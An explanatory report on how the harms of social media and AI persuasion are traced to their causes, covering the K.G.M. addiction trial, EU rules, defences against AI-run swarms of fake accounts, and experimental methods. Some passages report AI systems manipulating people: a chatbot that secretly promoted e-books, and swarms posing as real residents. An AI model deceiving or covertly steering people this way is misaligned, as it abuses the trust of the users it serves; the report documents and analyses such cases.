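Thousands of lawsuits in the United States accuse Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap of designing their platforms to addict children. A 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M., or Kaley, brought the first to go to trial. According to her lawsuit, she began using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and the platforms contributed to her depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with one's looks. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial.

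A federal law, Section 230, protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The plaintiffs therefore focused on design features such as autoplay and endless feeds, as the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) explains. The companies' lawyers objected that nobody can separate the features from the content, because a teenager wouldn't lose sleep over a blank screen.

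Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court rejected this argument in *Social Media Cases* (2025), a ruling on expert evidence. Under her ruling, a company can be liable for its design even if the harm would not have occurred without content. Jurors must exclude any harm caused by the company's decision to publish the content, much as they might separate an unfairly dismissed employee's depression over the dismissal from the effects of a divorce. Kuhl also noted that many studies had linked social media use to poor health whatever the children were watching, and she took this as a sign that design was responsible. That inference is weak, because a study that doesn't record what people watched can't rule out harmful posts as the explanation.

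The ruling distinguishes general causation (a product can cause a type of harm in at least some people) from specific causation (it harmed this plaintiff). On general causation, the plaintiffs' expert Gary Goldfield reviewed five years of meta-analyses, which are studies that pool the results of other studies. Goldfield then applied the Bradford Hill criteria, nine considerations for judging whether a correlation is causal, such as whether the cause came first and whether harm increases with exposure. The companies accused Goldfield of picking convenient studies and lumping all platforms and all harms together.

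California judges exclude experts whose reasoning is unsound and leave other disagreements to the jury, so Kuhl did not have to decide who was right about the science. In one earlier case, an appeal court allowed an expert to blame diesel exhaust for a man's lymphoma, although no study had reported that specific link. In another, it upheld the exclusion of an expert who had relied on a single drug trial, admitted that its result might be due to chance, and ignored studies that found nothing. Kuhl let Goldfield testify about causes, but not about what the companies should have known.

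At the trial, the experts who testified about K.G.M. contradicted each other. Kara Bagot, for the plaintiff, testified that YouTube had prepared the way for addiction to other platforms (California Insider, *Social Media Is Changing Children’s Brains, Expert Testifies in Trial*). Another psychiatrist ruled out family conflict as the cause of K.G.M.'s disorders (Yuan, 2026, *Family conflicts didn’t cause youth’s mental disorders, jury hears*).

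The defence psychiatrist Sonia Krishna blamed genetics and outside stress for the mental health struggles of the plaintiff, K.G.M. (Luciano-Adams (2026), *Genetics, Family History Behind Plaintiff’s Mental Health Struggles, Not Social Media*). Daily Journal's *Defense expert says plaintiff used social media as coping tool* (2026) reports that the defence expert thought K.G.M. would probably have had the same troubles without the platforms. A psychiatrist who had treated K.G.M. years earlier attributed them mainly to family conflict.

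K.G.M.'s former therapist, Victoria Burke, drew no conclusion about whether social media had directly caused her patient's problems, but under cross-examination called it a "contributing factor". The Straits Times' *Social media addiction trial takes new turn with therapist’s testimony* also describes an internal Meta study, cited by K.G.M.'s lawyer, in which teenagers with difficult lives more often said they used Instagram habitually or without meaning to. Both sides could use that finding, because unhappy teenagers may turn to Instagram for comfort or may be least able to stop using it.

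Google presented data showing that K.G.M. had averaged only half an hour a day on YouTube in recent years, but recent use is weak evidence against a claim that the damage began in childhood.

### The verdict

The Judicial Council of California's standard jury instruction, *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), defines a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. The factor must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. An optional sentence excludes conduct if the same harm would have happened without it. The plaintiff has to show that causation is more likely than not.

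On 25 March 2026, after nine days of deliberation, the jury found for K.G.M. Her lawyers said 10 of the 12 jurors agreed, one more than required. Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) shows that the jury answered yes to all seven questions about YouTube, including whether its negligence and its failure to warn users were each a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. The form had no question about which feature caused the harm, so the verdict doesn't establish whether autoplay mattered more than notifications. MLex reports $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70% of each.

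Kuhl refused a new trial on 9 June and again rejected the Section 230 defence, according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). Meta and YouTube both appealed in July (ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026)). If a higher court accepts the Section 230 defence, it could overturn the verdict without reconsidering what caused K.G.M.'s illness.

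### One plaintiff and the average teenager

A jury can reach a verdict about one person even when population studies disagree, because those studies mostly estimate averages. Suppose a platform leaves three teenagers in 100 worse off by one standard deviation and has no effect on the rest. The average moves by 0.03 standard deviations, which a study with 2,000 people in each group would usually miss. The feed experiments described earlier, which mostly measured political attitudes, have the same limitation. A study that finds no average effect is therefore weak evidence that a particular person was unharmed.

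A study that does find an effect can't settle an individual case either. Suppose 10% of light users and 15% of otherwise similar heavy users become depressed, and heavy use prevents no cases. Of every 15 depressed heavy users, 10 would have been depressed anyway. For one of the 15 picked at random, the chance that heavy use caused the depression is a third, so a plaintiff with no other evidence should lose.

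But K.G.M.'s jury also heard from her, her therapist and her school. Suppose a plaintiff's records show that her symptoms got worse after periods of heavy use, and that this pattern is three times as likely if the platform was a cause as if it wasn't. That raises the odds that it was a cause from 1:2 to 3:2, a probability of 60%, and she should win. If the pattern were only twice as likely, the probability would be exactly 50% and she should lose. Jurors don't have figures like these, so two sensible people could easily disagree.

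Even at 60%, four in ten such verdicts would be wrong. The law accepts this in civil cases because a stricter standard would leave more injured people without compensation. The example also covers only people who would otherwise have stayed well, but K.G.M. could win by showing that the platforms made existing problems worse.

### Settlements and penalties

Los Angeles juries have had little chance to repeat or contradict the verdict, because the next two teenagers due for trial settled or dropped their claims. Two more, S.J. and K.D.B., had settled with all four companies by early November, with Snap settling last. The next test trials are due to begin in March, according to Jones (2026) in *Snap settles with two teens during trial*.

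Plaintiffs also have reasons to settle. In April, Judge Kuhl refused to exclude evidence of other possible causes of plaintiffs' harm, such as sexual assault, according to Daily Journal's *Alternative cause evidence allowed in social media addiction trial* (2026). A fair test of causation needs that evidence, but a teenager may not want to discuss it in open court.

In August Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to nearly every US state and territory and to change how Instagram and Facebook work for teenagers. Of that, $5 billion depends on the states reaching similar deals with Snap, TikTok and YouTube. The agreement may affect far more teenagers than K.G.M.'s verdict, but it isn't evidence that the platforms harmed them, since a company may settle a case it expects to win if losing would be expensive enough.

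In New Mexico, the state accused Meta of misleading consumers about safety. Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* (2026) reports that the jury took less than a day to find Meta liable, and imposed $5,000 per violation, or $375 million. That works out at 75,000 violations. The size of the penalty depended on how many there were, and not on how ill any particular child had become. (A separate $25 billion penalty in New Mexico, in October, concerned data privacy and hate speech.)

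This approach suits effects that are small for each person, because someone whose opinion of a neighbour's politics has dropped by two points has no therapist's notes to offer as evidence and no obvious damages to claim.

### European rules on risk and manipulation

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess the "systemic risks" of their design and algorithms. These include "actual or foreseeable negative effects" on public debate and elections, and serious consequences for people's physical and mental well-being. Platforms must then take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against these risks. Because foreseeable effects count, a regulator need not wait for the harm to happen. Platforms must also consider deliberate manipulation through fake or automated accounts, so the Act covers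 hostile swarms as well as ranking algorithms that cause harm without any outside manipulation.

In February 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's design breaks these rules. It objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations, much the same features as in the American lawsuits, but it did not have to identify an injured child. The Commission said TikTok had failed to assess the risks properly, had disregarded signs of compulsive use such as how long minors spent on the app at night, and offered screen-time tools that were easy to dismiss. A preliminary finding is not a ruling that the company broke the law, and the company can respond to it.

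Under this approach, a company can still write a thorough assessment and change very little. Regulators then have to argue about whether a measure is "effective", which again raises the question of what the design does to people. The maximum fine, 6% of worldwide annual turnover, gives companies a reason to take that argument seriously.

The EU's AI Act has a narrower rule that requires more proof. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" if several further conditions are met:

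- The aim or effect is to materially distort the behaviour of a person or group, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- People take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Few of the cases described so far would clearly meet all these conditions. The invented nurse in the car park campaign is deceptive, but an unwanted car park is probably not significant harm. The chatbot that secretly promoted e-books changed many people's choices, but the harm was minor because they only ended up with a slightly less suitable novel. A cook who picks the most-clicked title hasn't purposefully manipulated anyone. The ban mentions harm to groups, which leaves some room to argue that many small harms add up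 to a significant one. Its clearest targets, though, are systems that seriously harm identifiable people, such as a chatbot that tricks pensioners out of their savings.

### Duties to disclose

Disclosure rules are easier to enforce, because an inspector can check for a label without measuring its effect. The AI Act requires chatbot developers to make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. It set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for this rule. The Digital Services Act requires that users be able to recognise adverts and see on whose behalf they appear.

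In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act. X had sold its blue "verified" tick without meaningfully checking who was behind each account. Its public archive of adverts and the access to data it gave researchers also fell short of the Act's requirements. The Commission did not have to show that the tick had led anyone to believe a fake account.

California's 2018 bot law, as originally passed, forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence a vote in an election. It defines a bot as an account whose posts are all, or substantially all, produced by software. The car park developer might escape the law because a council's planning decision isn't an election. The accounts would also fall outside the definition if an employee rewrote most of the posts.

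Labels may do little even if everyone applies them. In the e-book experiment, "Sponsored" labels had no clear effect on what people chose. An operator who already lies about being a retired nurse is also unlikely to add a truthful label. Labelling rules mostly bind businesses that want to obey the law, which is still useful if most of the persuasion comes from them.

### Defences against false crowds

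Schroeder and colleagues propose measures to deal with operators who ignore the law, and these measures don't require a finding about the effects of swarms. They aim to make swarms more expensive to run and easier to discover, since they don't expect any defence to stop every attack.

Platform defences would start with software that continuously scans for accounts whose behaviour is too coordinated to be independent. Because the software would assess behaviour, nobody would have to decide which opinions are true. Investigators first found the fox8 network through AI refusals its operators had posted by mistake, and platforms can't rely on operators making such mistakes.

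Real protest movements also coordinate, often in sudden bursts, so a detector can mistake them for swarms. Suppose a platform has 10,000 active groups, of which 100 are swarms. A detector that catches 90% of the swarms and wrongly flags 2% of the real groups will flag 90 swarms and 198 real groups. More than two thirds of the flagged groups would be real. To address such errors, Schroeder and colleagues propose public audits, disclosure when an account is flagged, and a process for correcting mistakes. These safeguards could work if a flag only starts an investigation, but if it automatically hides posts, a genuine campaign could stay hidden until after the vote it was about.

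Platforms may not want to look very hard for fake accounts, because these inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue. But a government that can order detection might also use that power against platforms or movements it dislikes. Schroeder and colleagues suggest enforcing the rules through app stores and advertising markets, which could drop platforms that don't comply. This would shift power to companies such as Google, which runs a major app store and a large advertising business, and also owns YouTube.

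They also propose optional "AI shields" that would label posts likely to come from a swarm and let users hide them or move them down. Scoring posts on the user's device would protect privacy. Pooling users' reports anonymously could warn others early, but a swarm could file false reports against its opponents and approve its own posts. Because the shield is optional, a bad score wouldn't remove a post for everyone, which limits the damage.

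An "AI Influence Observatory" would connect universities, charities and international bodies, which would agree on standards of evidence and publish verified reports of incidents. It wouldn't impose penalties itself, partly to avoid becoming a political weapon. But regulators could use its reports to justify sanctions, so governments would still have a reason to influence what it investigates. Having many independent members would make it harder for governments to do so, but would probably also delay its reports, which may then come too late to counter an operation that ends on election day.

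Schroeder and colleagues are most wary of their proposal for defensive AI agents, which would post corrections where investigators had confirmed manipulation. A government could use such agents to promote itself or drown out critics. The researchers would allow them only with independent oversight, public criteria and clear labels, and only in small numbers, because a flood of official replies would also crowd out people.

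Cutting the income from fake engagement avoids most arguments about speech. Platforms could refuse to pay for content that swarms spread, ignore fake likes when ranking posts or sharing revenue, and publish audited figures on bot traffic. If platforms refused payment outright, a rival could buy fake likes for an honest musician to cut off their income. Subtracting the fake likes and still paying for the real ones would avoid this. These measures would not deter a government that runs a swarm for political reasons, but they could hurt companies that sell swarm services, since their customers would get less for their money.

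### Proof that an account belongs to a person

The most direct defence against a crowd of fake accounts would be to check that each account belongs to a different person. Schroeder and colleagues consider stronger proof of identity one of the most promising ways to make mass manipulation expensive, but they list serious objections. Millions of people online have no identity documents, biometric checks threaten privacy, and criminals can hijack verified accounts. Dissidents and whistleblowers may be in danger if someone can link their posts to their names.

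Supporters of verifying that users are real people say it can be done while keeping them anonymous. In one possible design, an organisation checks once that an applicant is a real person who hasn't applied before, and issues a digital credential. When the person joins a forum, their device proves that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one. It also produces a code that is always the same for that person on that forum but different elsewhere. If the person tried to open a second account, the device would produce the same code and the forum would reject it. The forum never learns the person's name, but everyone depends on the issuer to be honest and to accept people who lack the usual documents.

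Schroeder and colleagues also suggest a small subscription fee, which is simpler. At $1 a month, a million fake accounts would cost $1 million a month, but the developer's 200 would cost only $200. The fee therefore protects small communities least, because a false majority there needs the fewest accounts.

Proof of personhood would be a bigger obstacle for the developer, who would need 200 real people. But it shows only that a person opened an account, not that they write its posts. The developer could pay 200 residents $20 each, or $4,000 in total, to lend their credentials to AI agents. Schroeder and colleagues propose repeated checks to catch hijacked accounts, but a resident who had lent a credential willingly could pass the check again.

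## Why diffuse effects are hard to trace to a cause

The jury in K.G.M.'s case had one person's history to examine. Most of the effects this report covers would be spread over thousands or millions of people, few of whom could describe what happened to them. The table shows how far the three questions about mass influence were answered in the main cases.

| Case | Who acted | What changed | Who is responsible | What made the answers possible |
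|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed influence operations | Often known | Unknown | Not decided | Account records, payments, operators' own prompts |
| Undisclosed Reddit experiment | Known | Partly known | Disputed | The researchers' admission, random choice of reply type |
| X feed experiment (Gauthier and colleagues) | Known | Known for seven weeks | Not asked | Random assignment to a feed |
| Chatbot bookshop | Known | Known for one choice | Not asked | Random assignment to a version of the shop |
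| AI words in podcasts | No single actor | Probably a temporary rise | Not asked | A dated launch, years of recordings |
| Michael Smith's streaming fraud | Known | Known: about $8 million diverted | Decided | Account and payment records |
| Moltbook (Li) | Partly known | Little lasting influence found | Not asked | Posting times, comparison with shuffled votes |
| K.G.M.'s lawsuit | Known | Decided for one person, under appeal | Decided, under appeal | Testimony, personal records, a civil standard of proof |

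Investigators who unmasked hidden operators had no randomly chosen comparison group, so they couldn't measure the operators' effects. Researchers have mostly measured effects in experiments they set up themselves, where they already knew who had acted. On Moltbook, Li found that four accounts had written 32% of all comments, with less than a second between comments. That is good evidence of common control, but it doesn't show that the comments influenced anyone.

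Smith's fraud is the exception, because all three questions have fairly complete answers. Each fake play took a calculable sum from other musicians' royalties, whereas nobody keeps comparable records of trust between neighbours.

### Effects too small for ordinary samples

Researchers usually plan an experiment to have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. For two equal groups that each answer one survey, the number of people needed is

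people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d², or about 15.7 ÷ d²

where d is the effect in standard deviations. Halving the effect quadruples the number.

| Effect (standard deviations) | People per group, one survey | People per group, with an earlier survey |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 390 | 140 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 565 |
| 0.06 | 4,360 | 1,570 |
| 0.03 | 17,400 | 6,280 |

The effects in the lower rows are typical of this field. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) found that leaving Facebook for six weeks improved people's emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations.

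Effects on votes can be even harder to detect. When half of people choose each side, the standard deviation is 50 percentage points, so a shift from 50% to 50.5% is an effect of 0.01 standard deviations. A study would need about 157,000 people per group to detect it. Yet in an electorate of 150 million, half a percentage point is 750,000 people, which could decide a close election.

The last column of the table shows how much it helps to survey the same people before and after. Most of the variation in survey answers comes from lasting differences between people, such as how warm they feel towards others in general. If the two sets of answers have a correlation of r, adjusting for the first set leaves 1 − r² of the variation. The table uses a correlation of 0.8, which leaves 36%. Even with a correlation of 0.9, the voting example would need about 30,000 people per group.

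Stray and colleagues used this method to test five alternative rankings. Roughly 2,700 people saw the normal rankings and nearly 7,000 saw altered ones. With a single survey at the end, the groups would have had to differ by about 0.045 standard deviations to reach significance, even if everyone had answered, and the effect they found was only 0.027.

Larger samples and repeated surveys don't remove bias. In the X experiment, 22.7% of people who had to change feeds dropped out, compared with 20.9% of those who didn't. Gauthier and colleagues checked that dropouts did not explain their results. But in a study designed to detect a half-point shift in votes, the same gap would create a false difference of about 1.2 points if the extra dropouts all supported the same side.

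### When treated people influence everyone else

Experiments usually change one person's feed and leave everyone else's alone. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (Felton, 2026) distinguishes the effect of such a local change from that of a global one, in which everybody's exposure changes. A local change is like one resident giving up smoking in a badly ventilated block of flats full of heavy smokers, because that resident still breathes the neighbours' smoke.

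Suppose sneering posts in a resident's own feed lower their trust in neighbours by 1 point, and living among people who all see such posts lowers it by another 3. Removing the posts from every feed in town would raise everyone's trust by 4 points. If researchers remove them from a random half of the feeds, everyone gains 1.5 points from having calmer neighbours, and the residents whose feeds were changed gain 1 more. When the researchers compare the two halves, they find a difference of 1 point and miss most of the benefit.

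Felton lists several ways other people's use of social media can affect someone who has quit. Friends may show them posts, pass on their low mood, or make plans online without them. News outlets may publish more negative stories because those get shared. Some indirect effects could be good, for example if widespread use puts pressure on companies to remove harmful material.

A Facebook experiment on voting shows how large indirect effects can be. Users saw a message that let them announce they had voted and showed how many others had. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that the message produced about 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 through users' friends. Counting only the direct effect would have missed more than four fifths of the total.

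Bak-Coleman and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the Meta election studies, where people on the chronological feed still saw posts that their friends had found through ranked feeds and reshared. They argue that problems like this usually push estimated effects towards zero.

Experiments do seem to understate effects that spread from person to person, but they can overstate effects when competitors adopt the same technology. If one candidate's AI-written messages gain a point when the rival has none, and the rival then buys the same software, the two gains may cancel out. An experiment on the first candidate's messages would correctly measure how persuasive they are but overstate the technology's effect on election results.

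### No unexposed group, and slow change

Once nearly everyone uses a system, people who don't are too unusual to serve as a comparison group. Researchers therefore ask users to stop, which doesn't measure the effect of starting. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to judging a language app by asking long-term users to give it up for a week. Those users would forget very little, even if the app had taught them a lot. In the X experiment, switching the ranking on changed opinions but switching it off didn't change them back, which suggests that studies of stopping can miss lasting effects.

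Felton suggests that an ideal comparison of 16-year-olds might have one group who spent 14 years without social media and then two years with it, and another who spent all 16 years without it. Actual experiments mostly take people who have used social media for years and have some of them stop for one to three weeks.

Short experiments can suggest the opposite of the long-term effect. Smokers who quit for two weeks become irritable and gain weight, so a two-week trial could make smoking look healthy.

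A short trial also cannot show whether an effect will keep growing. Suppose a feed shifts opinion by 0.01 standard deviations a month. If the shifts never fade, they add up to 1.2 standard deviations after ten years, which is a very large change. If a tenth of the accumulated shift fades each month, the total levels off at 0.1. After seven weeks the effect is about 0.016 in both cases, and no practical experiment of that length could tell them apart.

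### Adapting creators and combined causes

The people who write posts and the companies that rank them keep changing what they do. In a study cited by Bak-Coleman and colleagues, Frimer and others found a 23% rise in incivility among American politicians on Twitter and attributed it partly to the approval that rude tweets received. Experiments on readers don't detect such changes.

Adaptation also makes results outdated. When Gauthier and colleagues published their findings in 2026, the feed they had tested was almost three years old.

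Explaining a trend that has already happened is even harder. An experiment measures the effects of a cause, but people who worry about a decline in trust or in teenagers' mental health want to know what caused the decline. Felton knows of no formal method for dividing such a trend among its causes, and points out that two causes may strengthen each other.

Suppose hostile posts alone would raise distrust in a town by 1 point, a factory closure alone would raise it by 2, and both together raise it by 6. Without the posts, distrust would be 4 points lower. Without the closure, it would be 5 points lower. These contributions add up to 9 points, although distrust rose by only 6. Even with perfect data, there is no single correct percentage for the posts' share. Anyone who has to divide the blame between the platform and the factory's owners must choose a rule that can't be derived from the data.

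### Records that platforms hold

A platform has records of which posts each person saw and who their contacts are. Outside researchers have to reconstruct this from whatever participants agree to share. Of the 4,965 people in the X experiment's final sample, only 599 ran the software that recorded their feeds during the final survey, and the researchers obtained lists of followed accounts for 2,387.

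Companies also have the best means of dealing with interference. *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (2026) describes a method tested at Kuaishou, a video platform with hundreds of millions of users. Software maps who interacts with whom, then divides users into groups of similar size with as few links between groups as possible. Everyone in a group gets the same version, either with the new feature or without it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say companies have long used such methods to test their products, but that joint studies with academics about effects on society have still randomised individuals.

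The EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers request platform data. The data can show what people saw, but a log of posts doesn't record what they believed afterwards.

### What a null result leaves open

Suppose an experiment with 1,000 people in each of two groups finds no difference at all in how the groups vote. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would still run from about −4.4 to +4.4 percentage points. In an electorate of 150 million, that range includes shifts of up to about 6.6 million votes in either direction. A larger experiment can narrow the interval, but only for the effect of the change it tested, such as giving some people a different feed for seven weeks while everyone else's stays the same.

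People who believe in a diffuse harm can use these obstacles to answer almost any null result. They can say the trial was too short, began too late or left out the participants' friends. These objections may all be true, but none is evidence that the harm exists. The claim becomes testable only if its supporters say in advance what would count against it. A good candidate would be a two-year trial on whole towns showing that the effect is within 0.01 standard deviations of zero.

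A real mechanism can also have little effect overall. Community Notes adds user-written fact-checks to misleading posts on X. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe it as effective in experiments. But a simulation fitted to data from the 2020 American election predicted it would hardly reduce exposure to misinformation, because influential accounts spread so much of it before a note appears. Observations of the platform later confirmed that the notes came too late to reduce engagement much. The same could be true of AI persuasion, which works well on paid volunteers but may reach few people outside an experiment.

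### Randomising whole groups

If an experiment changes exposure for a group of connected people at the same time, it captures some of their influence on each other. A household is the smallest convenient group. In an experiment in 30 Indonesian cities, Princeton University and the polling firm SMRC asked 399 adults to give up social media for a month on their own, and 701 to do so with any other willing adults in their household. Another 402 carried on as usual.

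SMRC's *Efek Media Sosial Terhadap Kesehatan Mental* (2026) compared people who quit social media with a group that kept using it. Relative to that group, well-being rose by 0.8 points on a 100-point scale among those who quit alone and by 1.6 points among those asked to quit with their households. Only the household group's gain was statistically significant.

SMRC didn't test the two groups against each other, and chance could easily produce a gap of 0.8 points between groups of this size, so the result doesn't establish that quitting together works twice as well. Depression scores fell more among people who quit alone, by 2.1 points compared with 1.4 among those who quit together. According to Felton, only about a third of the other household members complied, so the experiment may understate the effect of quitting together.

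In *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread*, Jahani, Kolic and colleagues (2026) divided 80,154 Nigerian X users who had engaged with ethnic hate posts into 4,253 clusters of people who mentioned each other. They randomly chose clusters to receive video adverts in which Nigerian celebrities discouraged hate. They then switched each person's assignment with 18% probability, to vary how many of a person's contacts received the adverts.

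The adverts reached fewer than half of the people assigned to get them. Over 140 days, hate posts and reposts fell by 2.5% across the whole treated group, and about three quarters of that reduction lasted for the next four months. But total posting fell by 4.6%, so the campaign may have made people post less overall without making their posts less hateful.

The researchers found no sign that participants influenced each other. But only about 3% of the accounts that participants reposted belonged to other participants, and about 78% of the reposted accounts changed from month to month. Even a study designed to detect influence between users will find little if the users it groups together hardly interact.

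Jahani and colleagues found an indirect effect on 400 accounts that were outside the experiment but that participants had often reposted. For each additional percentage point of an account's audience that was assigned to the adverts, participants' reposts of its hate posts fell by 2.9%. Reposts by people outside the experiment fell by 2.1%, although that result was not statistically significant. The researchers suspect that once these accounts received fewer reposts, X's ranking showed them to fewer people. X could confirm this from its logs, but the researchers had to infer it from public posts.

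Randomising groups rather than individuals takes many more people, because members of a group tend to resemble each other. Suppose each town has 1,000 participants whose answers have a correlation of 0.01. Each town then provides about as much information as 91 independent people, by the formula used earlier for correlated judgements. Detecting an effect of 0.03 standard deviations would take about 192 towns in each arm of the experiment, or 384,000 people in total. If influence between residents doubled the effect, 48 towns in each arm would be enough.

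Such a trial would still miss national effects, because newspapers, politicians and popular creators don't change their behaviour in response to a trial in 48 towns.

### Staggered launches and withheld exposure

Researchers can also compare groups that gained access to a technology at different times. Facebook opened to American colleges one after another, and economists used the timing to estimate its effect on students' mental health. If a change follows the launch at each college, a single national event is an unlikely explanation. The method can fail if the order of the launches was related to something else about the colleges. It also can't measure very long-term effects, because the late colleges soon get access too, which leaves no unexposed group for comparison.

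New laws can allow similar comparisons. Indonesia now restricts how children under 16 use high-risk platforms. Mathai reports in *Indonesia blocks 4.8 million underage social media accounts* that platforms removed or deactivated 4.8 million suspected underage accounts in the first three months. Researchers could compare trends before and after the law, or with those in similar countries. But the number of accounts removed doesn't show how many children stopped using the platforms, since some have several accounts and others may open new ones. Felton adds that such comparisons are most credible for short-term effects, and that younger teenagers would still live among older ones who use social media.

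A platform could also withhold a feature from a random group of new users. It could run the test suggested earlier, in which some new users get a chronological feed from their first day, and continue it for three years to see whether effects accumulate. But those users would still read posts written to rank well, and some would probably leave or open a second account.

Hiding a hostile swarm's posts from some people may be the most ethical way to study it, because researchers wouldn't have to run a swarm themselves. A platform that suspects a set of accounts is a swarm could hide their posts in a random half of the affected communities while it investigates, then survey people in both halves. Comparing the halves would measure the harm done after detection but not before, and only for swarms the platform can detect.

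Felton, like Bak-Coleman and colleagues, recommends combining methods with different weaknesses, as scientists did to establish that smoking causes lung cancer. More studies with the same weakness don't help. If one survey can't show whether social media makes teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers use it more, ten similar surveys can't either. A study that follows the same teenagers over time could show which came first, even if it had other faults.
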